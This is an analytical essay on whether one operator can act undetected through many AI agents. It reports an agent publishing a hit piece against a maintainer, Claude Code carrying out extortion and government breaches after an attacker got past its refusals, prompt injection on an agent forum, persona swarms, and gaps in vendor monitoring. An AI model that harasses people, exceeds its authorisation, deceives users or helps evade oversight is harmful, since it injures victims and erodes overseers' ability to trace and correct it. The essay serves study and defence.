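# Can one person use many AI systems to impose their will undetected, and why does it matter that directed and autonomous behaviour look alike?

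## What does it mean for one person to act unseen through many AI systems?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a program loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. Agents write code, send messages, browse websites and post on forums, mostly through ordinary accounts, and one person can run many of them at once. People who deal with an agent see an account name and what the account does, but not who set up the agent or what that person told it. Whether someone could exploit this to get their way undetected depends partly on facts, but "undetected" and "the AI acted on its own" can each mean several things, so both need defining first.

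A small case from February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) called the agent untraceable. He charted its activity on GitHub, where it had submitted the code, and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the software was running by itself at the time. The activity record did not show whether somebody had started the session with an order to retaliate against anyone who got in the way.

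Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward, still anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that this person called the episode a "social experiment". They denied having ordered the post or read it before it went up. They then deleted the machines the agent ran on, which left its internals unrecoverable, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* Nobody can therefore check their account. Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog, had already objected to the word "autonomous" in a comment under *Malicious AI* (2026). He wrote that without seeing the prompt, we don't know whether the agent acted autonomously.

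### Who is involved, and what each of them can see

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it instructions and holds the account or machine it runs on. The vendor is the company that hosts the model the agent calls, and it keeps logs of those calls.

An operator steers an agent mainly through written instructions. The model receives the system prompt before any other text. It sets the model's role and rules, and outsiders normally never see it. OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun, builds part of the system prompt from a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality in about a page of plain English. Other files hold the agent's memory and standing tasks. A scheduler starts the agent at intervals, and the model reads the files and any new messages, then picks an action. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model,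 which picks the next one, and the whole process can run while the operator is asleep.

No outsider can see everything that happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the agent's actions but not the model calls behind them, while the vendor sees the calls and the account that paid for them but not what the agent then did. Neither alone can match the actions to the calls. MJ Rathbun's operator made this harder by switching between models from several vendors, so that no one company had the whole record. If an operator runs a model on their own hardware, there is no vendor to see the calls.

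### Four things that "undetected" can mean

Sometimes nobody complains because nobody notices the effect. Suppose one person runs forty accounts on a town's planning forum, each with its own history and writing style, and the discussion drifts towards a view that few residents hold.

In other cases people notice the effect but don't realise an AI caused it. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the persona in the conversation. A victim who discovers the fraud will look for a human scammer. Ordinary products do little to prevent this confusion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI.

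People can also know that an AI did something without being able to identify its operator. In 2026 an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. But as Chocron and colleagues point out, nothing in the attack traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI, whose internal evaluation had produced the agent. The agent's origin became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

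Finally, everyone may know who operates an AI system without knowing whether the operator wanted what it did. For example, a company might tell its customer-retention agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. Customers may know which company is writing to them, but they can't tell from the messages whether a manager asked for the harassment.

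Some of these four can be known while others stay hidden. In a romance scam, there is little doubt about what the operator wants, but no clue to who the operator is. With the retention agent, the operator is known but what they want is unclear. In the MJ Rathbun case, the effect and the AI were plain from the start, but the operator has not given a name and their wishes are still disputed.

People most often confuse the questions of who runs an agent and whether anyone decided what it did, so the two need separate names. Operator tracing means linking an agent's visible action to the account or person who runs it. Directedness means how far a human instructed a given action. The literature has no consistent terms for these. Chocron and colleagues use "agent attribution" for operator tracing, while *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same phrase for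 directedness.

### Four possible causes of one visible act

The operator may have ordered the visible act, the attack on Shambaugh. That would make it a directed action, which is one that a human instructed either in detail or by setting a goal that plainly includes it. Or the agent may have chosen the attack without any such instruction, which would make it an autonomous action.

A third possibility is that an outsider planted instructions in something the agent read. The hijacked agent then carries out a stranger's orders under its operator's name, so one person could act through many agents without owning any. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) examined 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, and classed 3,378 of them (about 1.5%) as explicitly malicious. Some tried to harvest passwords and keys, and others tried to get agents to install untrusted add-ons or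 run commands on their host machines. 10a Labs warns that a few people could sway large numbers of agents this way, often without their operators' knowledge. The study did not measure how many agents followed the malicious instructions.

The cause may also lie in the model, whatever instructions the operator wrote. Training can leave a model with a tendency that nobody intended, and someone could also deliberately train a model to serve a particular person or group, which researchers call a secret loyalty. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes separating the model's influence from the configuration's by varying the agent's role, goals and rules. If the behaviour persists, the model is the more likely source. The method seems sensible, but it is untested, and a victim who has only one blog post to examine cannot change the agent's configuration.

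In *The Operator Came Forward*, a later post in his series, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human posing as one. As evidence of autonomy, he cited the speed of the work, its factual hallucinations and the fact that the agent attacked nobody else. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours, and may have invented the instructions they later published. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target of the attack. They also leave out hijacking, even though the operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, where someone could have planted the idea. I know of no evidence that anyone did.

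The 5% for a human in disguise also deserves to be taken seriously. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that without special methods nobody can tell whether the talk of consciousness on the Moltbook forum came from AI systems or from operators who had found that it drew attention.

### From dictation to permission

Directed and autonomous behaviour are two ends of a scale. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe instructions that range from "be helpful" to the exact text of a post, the community to post it in and the hour to post it, which leave the agent to do little more than publish it. They argue that no outside observer can tell where on this scale a single post falls.

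An operator may instead set a broad goal, such as making money, and leave the means to the agent. An act then counts as directed if the goal plainly includes it. "Get this maintainer to accept the code, whatever it takes" includes personal pressure, while "Fix bugs in scientific software" does not. Many real goals fall between these two, and people will disagree in good faith about which acts they include.

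At the far end, the operator supplies a personality and permission to act. By its operator's account, MJ Rathbun was close to this. It had a general assignment to find and fix bugs and blog about the work, and when it reported a comment from a human, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

An operator can give an agent permission by leaving instructions out of its personality file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints OpenClaw's default version, which includes instructions to be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to ask before acting externally. The version that MJ Rathbun's operator published has neither instruction. It describes the agent as a programming god, instructs it not to stand down, and makes everything "fair game" apart from leaking private information and being obnoxious.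 It contains no order to attack anyone. Shambaugh describes two scenarios in which the agent acted autonomously. In one, the operator wrote the file much as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent rewrote the file over time, which OpenClaw allows. The operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down was added.

Wilson and colleagues found some evidence that a personality file, a page of plain English, can change an agent's conduct a great deal. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Among agents that shared a model and differed only in the personality file, the average length of a contribution ranged from 9 to 261 words. The agent with an argumentative file used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the one with the default file. However, the study had only one agent per setting and measured style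 rather than harm, and the wake-up message included an instruction for these agents to follow their files.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer the most useful scale for how closely a human is involved. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they give the same agent, with the same tools, the same request at each level, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

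| Level | User's role | What the user does | The same request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The user edits the plan, delegates the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but cannot take over | The agent does the research and asks which literature to explore further |
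| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent works alone, asking for a login and a yes to the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

(Their "operator" is the most hands-on kind of user. Everywhere else here the word means whoever set the agent up, however little they do afterwards.)

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy. MJ Rathbun had a lot of both, because it could publish to the open web and nobody read the post first.

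On this scale it sits between levels 4 and 5, since the agent did check in and the operator let it continue. This drift from approving to observing is probably common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a product change when it reported this. As it says, most of the prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, but a user who approves nearly all of them is still close to being an observer.

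These levels measure how involved the user is while the agent works, so they don't show whether someone directed it beforehand. Someone who writes a list of targets, starts a level 5 agent and leaves it running has directed everything that follows. The 59 hours of activity in Shambaugh's case are decent evidence that nobody was steering the agent closely at the time, but almost no evidence about the orders it was given at the start.

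### What "imposing one's will" covers

The phrase covers three kinds of result that other people would have refused if asked openly. The first is breaking into systems to take data, money or control of machines. The second is manufacturing opinion, which means making a view look more widely held than it is or a person look worse than they are. The third and most ambitious is capturing an institution, by gaining control over what a company, agency or government decides without going through the process that is supposed to grant it.

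Theft, manufactured opinion and institutional capture require different kinds of concealment. A thief can succeed even if the victim discovers the theft and knows that an AI carried it out, as long as nobody traces the operator. Manufactured opinion loses most of its influence once readers learn that one person wrote all of it, even if they don't know who. Someone capturing an institution has to hide the effect itself, at least until it is too late to reverse.

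## What has one operator done through AI agents, and who noticed?

Most of the public evidence about single operators concerns computer break-ins. Investigators have described several of them in enough detail to count the victims, and in one case the individual commands. There is much less evidence on manufactured opinion, and it consists mainly of a policy paper about what may be coming, a simulation, and an experiment on Reddit users who didn't know they were taking part.

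### Seventeen extortion victims in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, whereas ransomware gangs usually lock the files. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

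The human gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which set out preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code did much of the remaining work, scanning thousands of possible entry points, helping to break into networks and sorting the data it copied. It read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's figures. It also wrote "profit plans", which compared the likely returns from blackmailing the organisation, selling its data, or targeting individuals named in the files.

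This was directed action, because the operator's goal plainly included extortion. But Anthropic describes the instruction file as only a guide, and says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. So Claude, rather than a human, may well have chosen the sum demanded from a victim.

The criminal stayed involved while the agent worked, however. Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which covers a later case, that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign. But the agent let one person do much more. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that the same work would once have taken "maybe a team of sophisticated actors" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). That is an expert's judgement, and nobody has timed a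 human team on the same job.

The victims learned of the theft when ransom notes appeared on their machines. They could not have learned from such a note that an AI had written it or carried out the break-in. Anthropic had identified the operation by June 2025, though it doesn't explain what first drew its attention. It banned the accounts. It also began to build a classifier (a program that flags a particular kind of activity) and a second detection method that would let its standard enforcement catch similar behaviour. This suggests that standard enforcement could not reliably catch it before. Anthropic has not named the person.

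### Nine Mexican agencies

The fullest record of an apparently lone operator comes from Mexico. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine government agencies and took tax, vehicle, civil registry and patient records. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), investigators recovered 1,088 prompts written by the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI executed in response, over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so the operator kept giving instructions throughout.

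The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the breaches. *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, gives Gambit's early estimate of 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. In later coverage, the figure is 195 million identities. Mexico has about 130 million people, so this cannot be a count of living taxpayers.

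The operator used Claude Code to work inside the networks and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data that came out, then used the analysis to set Claude new tasks. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that the AI produced thousands of reports with instructions on which internal targets to attack next. The operator also asked Claude where else they might find government identities, and Claude supplied many of the ideas. Simpson took the question as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic.

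At a water utility in Monterrey, the model went further. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the operator had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and had asked Claude to gather intelligence across the utility's office network. Claude found a server connecting it to the systems that monitor and control the plant. Without any briefing on industrial systems, Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a significant target and researched ways in. An automated attempt to guess the password failed, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

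It is unclear whether anyone decided to target a city's water supply. The operator seems to have wanted whatever the network held, which arguably includes this server, but the idea of targeting it came from the model. Dragos also cautions against reading too much into the episode, because none of the techniques were new and Dragos has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

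Some details of the campaign are uncertain. Check Point Research describe a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) attributes the campaign to "a small group of individuals". Both accounts rest on Gambit's work, and chat logs don't show how many people were typing. According to Gambit, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, but several of the victims were hacked manually. OpenAI told Bloomberg that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of GPT-4.1 processing stolen data, unless the tools refused only some of the requests.

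Gambit found this because the attacker left the evidence in public. Its researchers were testing new ways to watch hackers online when they came across extensive Claude conversations about the breaches. The agencies had raised no alarm. Even after Gambit published, Mexico's tax authority said its access logs showed no evidence of a breach, the national electoral institute said it had identified none, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems.

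Gambit may be wrong about these three, they may not want to admit a breach, or they may have missed it. The attacker claimed to be hunting for a bug bounty, the reward that organisations pay to people who report security flaws, and told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker eventually got past its refusals. If they also managed to delete these records, a review of the logs would find very little.

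### What a state group did differently

For comparison, Anthropic's espionage report describes a later case in which the operator was a group. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

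The humans picked the targets and built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks, which it handed to several copies of Claude. They then made a few decisions, such as whether to move from looking around to breaking in, and what data to take at the end. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pattern of the activity and its pace, which reached several operations per second, faster than anyone could type.

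So GTG-1002, the well-staffed group, gave each attack less attention than the lone operators did. The extortionist stayed involved throughout, and whoever attacked the Mexican agencies wrote more than a thousand prompts. As of early 2026, the documented lone operators were more like people working with a very capable assistant than commanders of unattended agents. GTG-1002's human operators still had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including credentials that didn't work.

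Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Until then, the operators had avoided detection by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Outsiders can check little of this account. Check Point Research points out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own systems, and some independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. The 80 to 90% figure therefore depends on Anthropic's own account.

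The gap between states and individuals may have narrowed since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Even without a skill advantage, a state can protect its hackers from arrest and use stolen intelligence in ways that a lone criminal can't.

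### An agent that ran on other people's accounts

All the operators so far relied on commercial AI companies that could see their requests and close their accounts. An agent that Symantec's Threat Hunter Team captured in the summer of 2026 avoided that dependence by searching the internet for AI services that their owners had left exposed and running on those (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Somebody else paid for the computing, and if a vendor noticed the abuse, its records would lead to the person whose account had been taken over.

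Symantec also caught the agent through this habit. The team had set up a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, that imitated an unprotected AI service. When the agent tried to use the decoy as its model, it sent over a full set of instructions. These described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was meant to find vulnerable machines, steal credentials and databases, install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker, and reinfect machines whose owners had cleaned them.

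As designed, this is far closer to unattended operation than anything the extortionist did. Symantec's researchers wrote that an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work". But the honeypot didn't execute the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was for but not what it had achieved. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that was all of its traffic, so the total doesn't show how widely this agent had spread. Nobody has identified the operator or established that there was only one.

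Other criminals have been collecting the means to do the same. Check Point Research describe a platform called Bissa Scanner, which had been running since September 2025 and had broken into more than 900 systems. Its operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw to maintain the platform's code and decide which victims were worth pursuing. The platform searched the stolen files specifically for keys to AI accounts. The operator probably planned to use these in later attacks, which would appear to come from the keys' owners. Researchers published the case in April 2026, after finding a server the operator had left exposed.

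### Manufactured opinion: the theory

The main argument that one person could do something similar to public opinion comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy paper in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026). They define a swarm as many AI personas that pursue one aim while appearing to be independent people, and argue that a single adversary could run thousands of them.

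In the process they describe, the agents first map who talks to whom on a social network and what each community believes. Each persona then joins a community, picks up its slang and posts at its own irregular hours. The swarm tries out many versions of a message, measures the reactions and spreads whichever works best. It can continue for months or years, because agents don't get tired or need paying. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so readers who see the same view from many apparently unconnected people start to treat it as the majority view.

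A swarm, like the forty accounts on the planning forum, works only while readers mistake one person's opinion for the opinions of many people. Existing detectors may not help, since they mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and a good swarm would vary its wording and timing.

Much of this has yet to happen. Schroeder and colleagues call swarms an "imminent development" and expect human operators to keep steering them in the near term. They add that a swarm cannot improve its messages without some measurable feedback. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a news release from the university of one of the paper's contributors, says, "Full-scale AI swarms remain theoretical". The early warning signs it lists are deepfakes and fabricated news outlets, which fall far short of thousands of coordinated personas.

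Older campaigns should also lower expectations. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts around the 2016 US election, is probably the best-known example. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content there, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame this on the cost of human labour, crude messages and slow adjustment, all of which language models could fix. They also cite laboratory studies in which conversations with AI shifted deeply held beliefs.

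The main question is whether this carries over to social media. Better and cheaper messages won't achieve much if they still reach mainly people who already agree. A swarm would have to get into communities the older accounts never reached, and hold people's attention there as well as a one-to-one laboratory conversation does. The paper gives reasons to think agents could do this, but no example of it happening.

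According to Schroeder and colleagues, exposure defeats such a campaign if the operator wants a particular view to win. An operator who mainly wants people to distrust each other may welcome being found out, because readers who learn that one swarm fooled them will start to suspect real people too.

### A simulated campaign and a real one

Lukasz Olejnik, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, describes an attempt to run such a campaign from start to finish without exposing real people to it. He and his colleagues built a simulated social network called IO Factory. In the main experiments, it had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 AI agents posing as users. An AI campaign manager guided the agents.

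Before each run, the researchers specified which opinions to shift, in which direction and within what limits. The AI system did everything after that. Its agents studied the network, developed storylines, set up their presence, and posted and amplified material. Another program checked each proposed action against the rules. The manager measured how far opinion had moved and revised its guidance, and the cycle repeated.

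One campaign tried to raise support for eating insects and trust in Russia at the same time. Another tried to lower trust in public institutions. All three measures moved in the intended direction compared with runs without the campaign. Runs with up to 100,000 simulated users gave consistent results. Olejnik's account gives no numerical effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the shifts were large enough to matter.

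The experiment is good evidence that current models can manage the whole process without a person approving each step, but much weaker evidence that the process would persuade anyone. The simulation's design determines how its users change their minds, which may have little to do with how real people behave. The main experiments also had one agent for every ten users. To match that on a network of a million people, an operator would need 100,000 convincing accounts and have to keep the platform from removing them.

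In a real campaign of this kind, every post would still count as directed, because people chose the goal that the posts served.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich experimented on real people by posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview. Users of this Reddit forum state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The team didn't tell the forum about the experiment. Its accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the comment could be tailored to them.

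In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written them. This is the nearest thing to a field test of the swarm argument, but the researchers read each comment before posting it, so the system was not running unattended. Each comment also tried to persuade one person who had asked for counterarguments, and the accounts did not create a false majority. The draft also never went through peer review, because the team decided not to publish it after the dispute that followed.

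The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and informed users the following month. The moderators complained to the university that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics committee again. The researchers replied that telling people would have ruined the test, that they had screened every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know what malicious operators could do. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. He also claimed that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts.

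The researchers' last argument has some force, since a propagandist would not have asked for consent either, and evidence from real users is scarce. But the people deceived to get that evidence included some who had confided in an invented rape survivor. A study could probably have established the same facts about the risk with participants who agreed in advance to meet some AI accounts without knowing which ones.

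### The operations nobody found

The table compares the real cases under each of the four senses of "undetected". It omits Olejnik's simulation because the simulation involved nobody who could have noticed anything.

| Case | Did the people affected notice? | Who recognised an AI? | Is the operator known? | Is it clear what the operator wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Yes, from the ransom notes | Anthropic | No public name; Anthropic banned the accounts | Yes: money |
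| Mexican agencies | Three deny a breach or found no sign of one | Gambit, from conversations left in public | No, and there may have been more than one | Partly: identities, for an unknown purpose |
| GTG-1002 | Unclear; Anthropic notified some of them | Anthropic, from its own monitoring | Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes: intelligence |
| Agent captured by Symantec | No victims on record | Symantec, from a decoy | No | Yes: credentials and cryptocurrency |
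| Zurich experiment on Reddit | No user did, according to the researchers | Not the users; Reddit says it caught many of the accounts as fakes | Yes, because the researchers came forward | Yes, by their own account |

A table like this can include only operations that somebody found, so we cannot calculate a detection rate from it. We would see five known cases whether investigators had caught all of five operations or 1% of five hundred.

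The known cases are not a fair sample either. Check Point Research note that every operation in their digest came to light through the attacker's own carelessness or a vendor's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. (The later Hugging Face intrusion is an exception, since the company detected it.) Careful operators who avoid commercial vendors are therefore the most likely to be missing. Vendors also publish their most striking cases. In a statement quoted by WDBO, Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". The public record probably exaggerates how impressive the average misuse of AI is and undercounts the best-hidden operations.

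Victims have trouble spotting AI because, as Check Point Research found, commands from an AI look much like those of a skilled human. AI's role can also be missing from incident reports. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI directing the whole attack, so a security team could fill in its report correctly and have nowhere to record this crucial fact.

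Decoy servers avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on a vendor's announcements or an attacker's mistakes, and they also record ordinary attacks. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes decoys designed to distinguish AI agents from other attackers by planting instructions that a language model might follow and timing the responses. Over about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one in a million. These figures predate every intrusion described above, so they are weak evidence about 2026. They also cover only attackers who happen to find a decoy, which a person with a chosen target might never do. But repeating the exercise every year could at least measure a trend.

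The same cases can be read in a more reassuring way. Anthropic caught GTG-1002, and apparently the extortionist, because their agents ran on its servers. Anyone who commits a crime through a hosted model describes each step to a company that keeps records, which a human hacker doesn't normally do. Chocron and colleagues point out that even malicious operators tend to use hosted models, which are the most capable and the easiest to set up. They also argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, and that ordinary investigative methods are adequate for individual incidents. They worry instead about the number of incidents, since each one needs its own investigation across several organisations.

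This reading is right about the records, but it holds only if someone looks at them in time. Whoever attacked the Mexican agencies used commercial models for about seven weeks. According to The Star, Anthropic investigated after Gambit brought its claims, while OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts but didn't say when. Bissa Scanner's operator also used Claude, and outsiders exposed the platform about seven months after it started. These cases are among the few outside checks on vendor monitoring, which didn't stop either operation early. Two cases can't establish how often vendors fail, but they do show that an operation running on a vendor's servers won't necessarily be caught.

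Vendors can also catch an account more easily than the person behind it. Anthropic closed the extortionist's accounts but has not publicly identified the person who used them. That person could presumably open new accounts or use stolen ones. An operator can also avoid vendors altogether. Olejnik ran his main experiments on Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware. A thief gains a lot from the most capable model available, but a propagandist may need only one that writes convincing posts. If so, vendors' monitoring will do more to stop theft than to stop propaganda.

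## Why can an outside observer not tell a directed action from an autonomous one?

A ransom note makes it fairly obvious that somebody wanted money, but most of what agents do gives outsiders much less evidence of human intent. If an agent posts a complaint about a company, its operator may have dictated the complaint, hinted at it, or known nothing about it. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which from the post alone. They think a better detector wouldn't help, because the post doesn't contain that information.

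### The argument step by step

Zerhoudi and colleagues give every post a hidden indicator, z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. Outsiders see only a set of observables, X: the text, its timing, the community where it appeared, and the votes and replies it received. The question is whether an outsider can ever determine z from X.

Suppose an agent, unprompted, complains about a seed company on a gardening forum at ten past three. It could have produced exactly the same post if its operator had privately told it the day before to post a short complaint about that company, in the forum's usual style, at about that time. If that instruction seems too loose to guarantee a match, the operator could have dictated the words. Other users can't see the instruction, so they have no reason to vote or reply differently. X is the same in both cases, while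 z is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same reasoning applies to any autonomous post, because operators can write whatever instructions they like.

Zerhoudi and colleagues use only two values of z, although they accept that direction comes in degrees. They reason that an observer who can't tell dictation from complete independence also can't tell where a post falls between the two.

Statisticians call a hidden quantity non-identifiable when no amount of observable data can determine it. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives the standard definition, which is that a model is identifiable if different values of its hidden parameters always produce different distributions of observable data. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite this paper but apply the idea to z, which describes one post, whereas the paper's parameters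 describe a whole population. Someone could know exactly how height varies among men and among women and still be unable to tell the sex of a person who is 170 cm tall.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' argument is informal, so they are right to call their result a conjecture, although their conclusion describes the paper as showing a structural limit. The argument establishes that an operator could have directed any post that looks autonomous, but not that an agent could plausibly have written any directed post unprompted. An operator can prove they directed a post by announcing its exact words and time the day before. They can't prove to outsiders that a post was autonomous, because outsiders can't rule out a private instruction.

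### Possible does not mean equally likely

The construction shows that every post could have a directed version, but not how likely that version is. The closest parallel is the detection of AI-written text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) analyses this problem by imagining two lotteries over all possible essays, one for human writers and one for AI. If both lotteries can produce a given essay, even the best possible detector, which knows both lotteries exactly, can't be certain of its source. When the two sources are equally common, this detector's error rate is half the overlap between the lotteries. That is 50% if the lotteries are identical and zero if they have no essay in common. In these terms, the conjecture is that directed and autonomous posts overlap, and the amount of overlap is an empirical question.

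Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far an observer can get. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of direction after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if directed ÷ probability if autonomous)

Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that a human directed some act. Out of 100 such acts, 30 would be directed and 70 autonomous. The investigator learns that the agent acted in the afternoon, which is true of half of each kind. That leaves 15 directed acts and 35 autonomous ones, so the chance is still 30%. Suppose instead the investigator learns that the act hurts a business rival of the operator, which is true of 40% of directed acts but only 10% of autonomous ones. That leaves 12 directed acts and 7 autonomous ones, so the chance rises to 12 in 19, or about 63%. Another clue of the same strength would raise it to about 87%,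 provided the two clues are independent.

The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting chance that a human directed the act | After evidence equally likely either way | After evidence 4 times likelier under direction | After evidence 20 times likelier under direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

So the conjecture rules out certainty from X alone, but it leaves room for a well-founded opinion.

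The starting figure is hard to choose because nobody has good data on it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, reports tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July 2026. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the rate for ordinary products is presumably lower. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 0.004%. An investigator also needs to know how often operators order such acts, which neither figure covers. The investigator should probably try several starting figures and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

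More posts from the same account can help. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied to the claim that nobody could detect AI text once models wrote enough like people. It points out that an account usually offers many samples. If human and machine text differ at all, the best possible detector improves exponentially with the number of independent samples. The same should hold for an agent whose posts are all directed or all autonomous. It fails if the operator directs only one post in a hundred, because the other 99 reveal little about that one.

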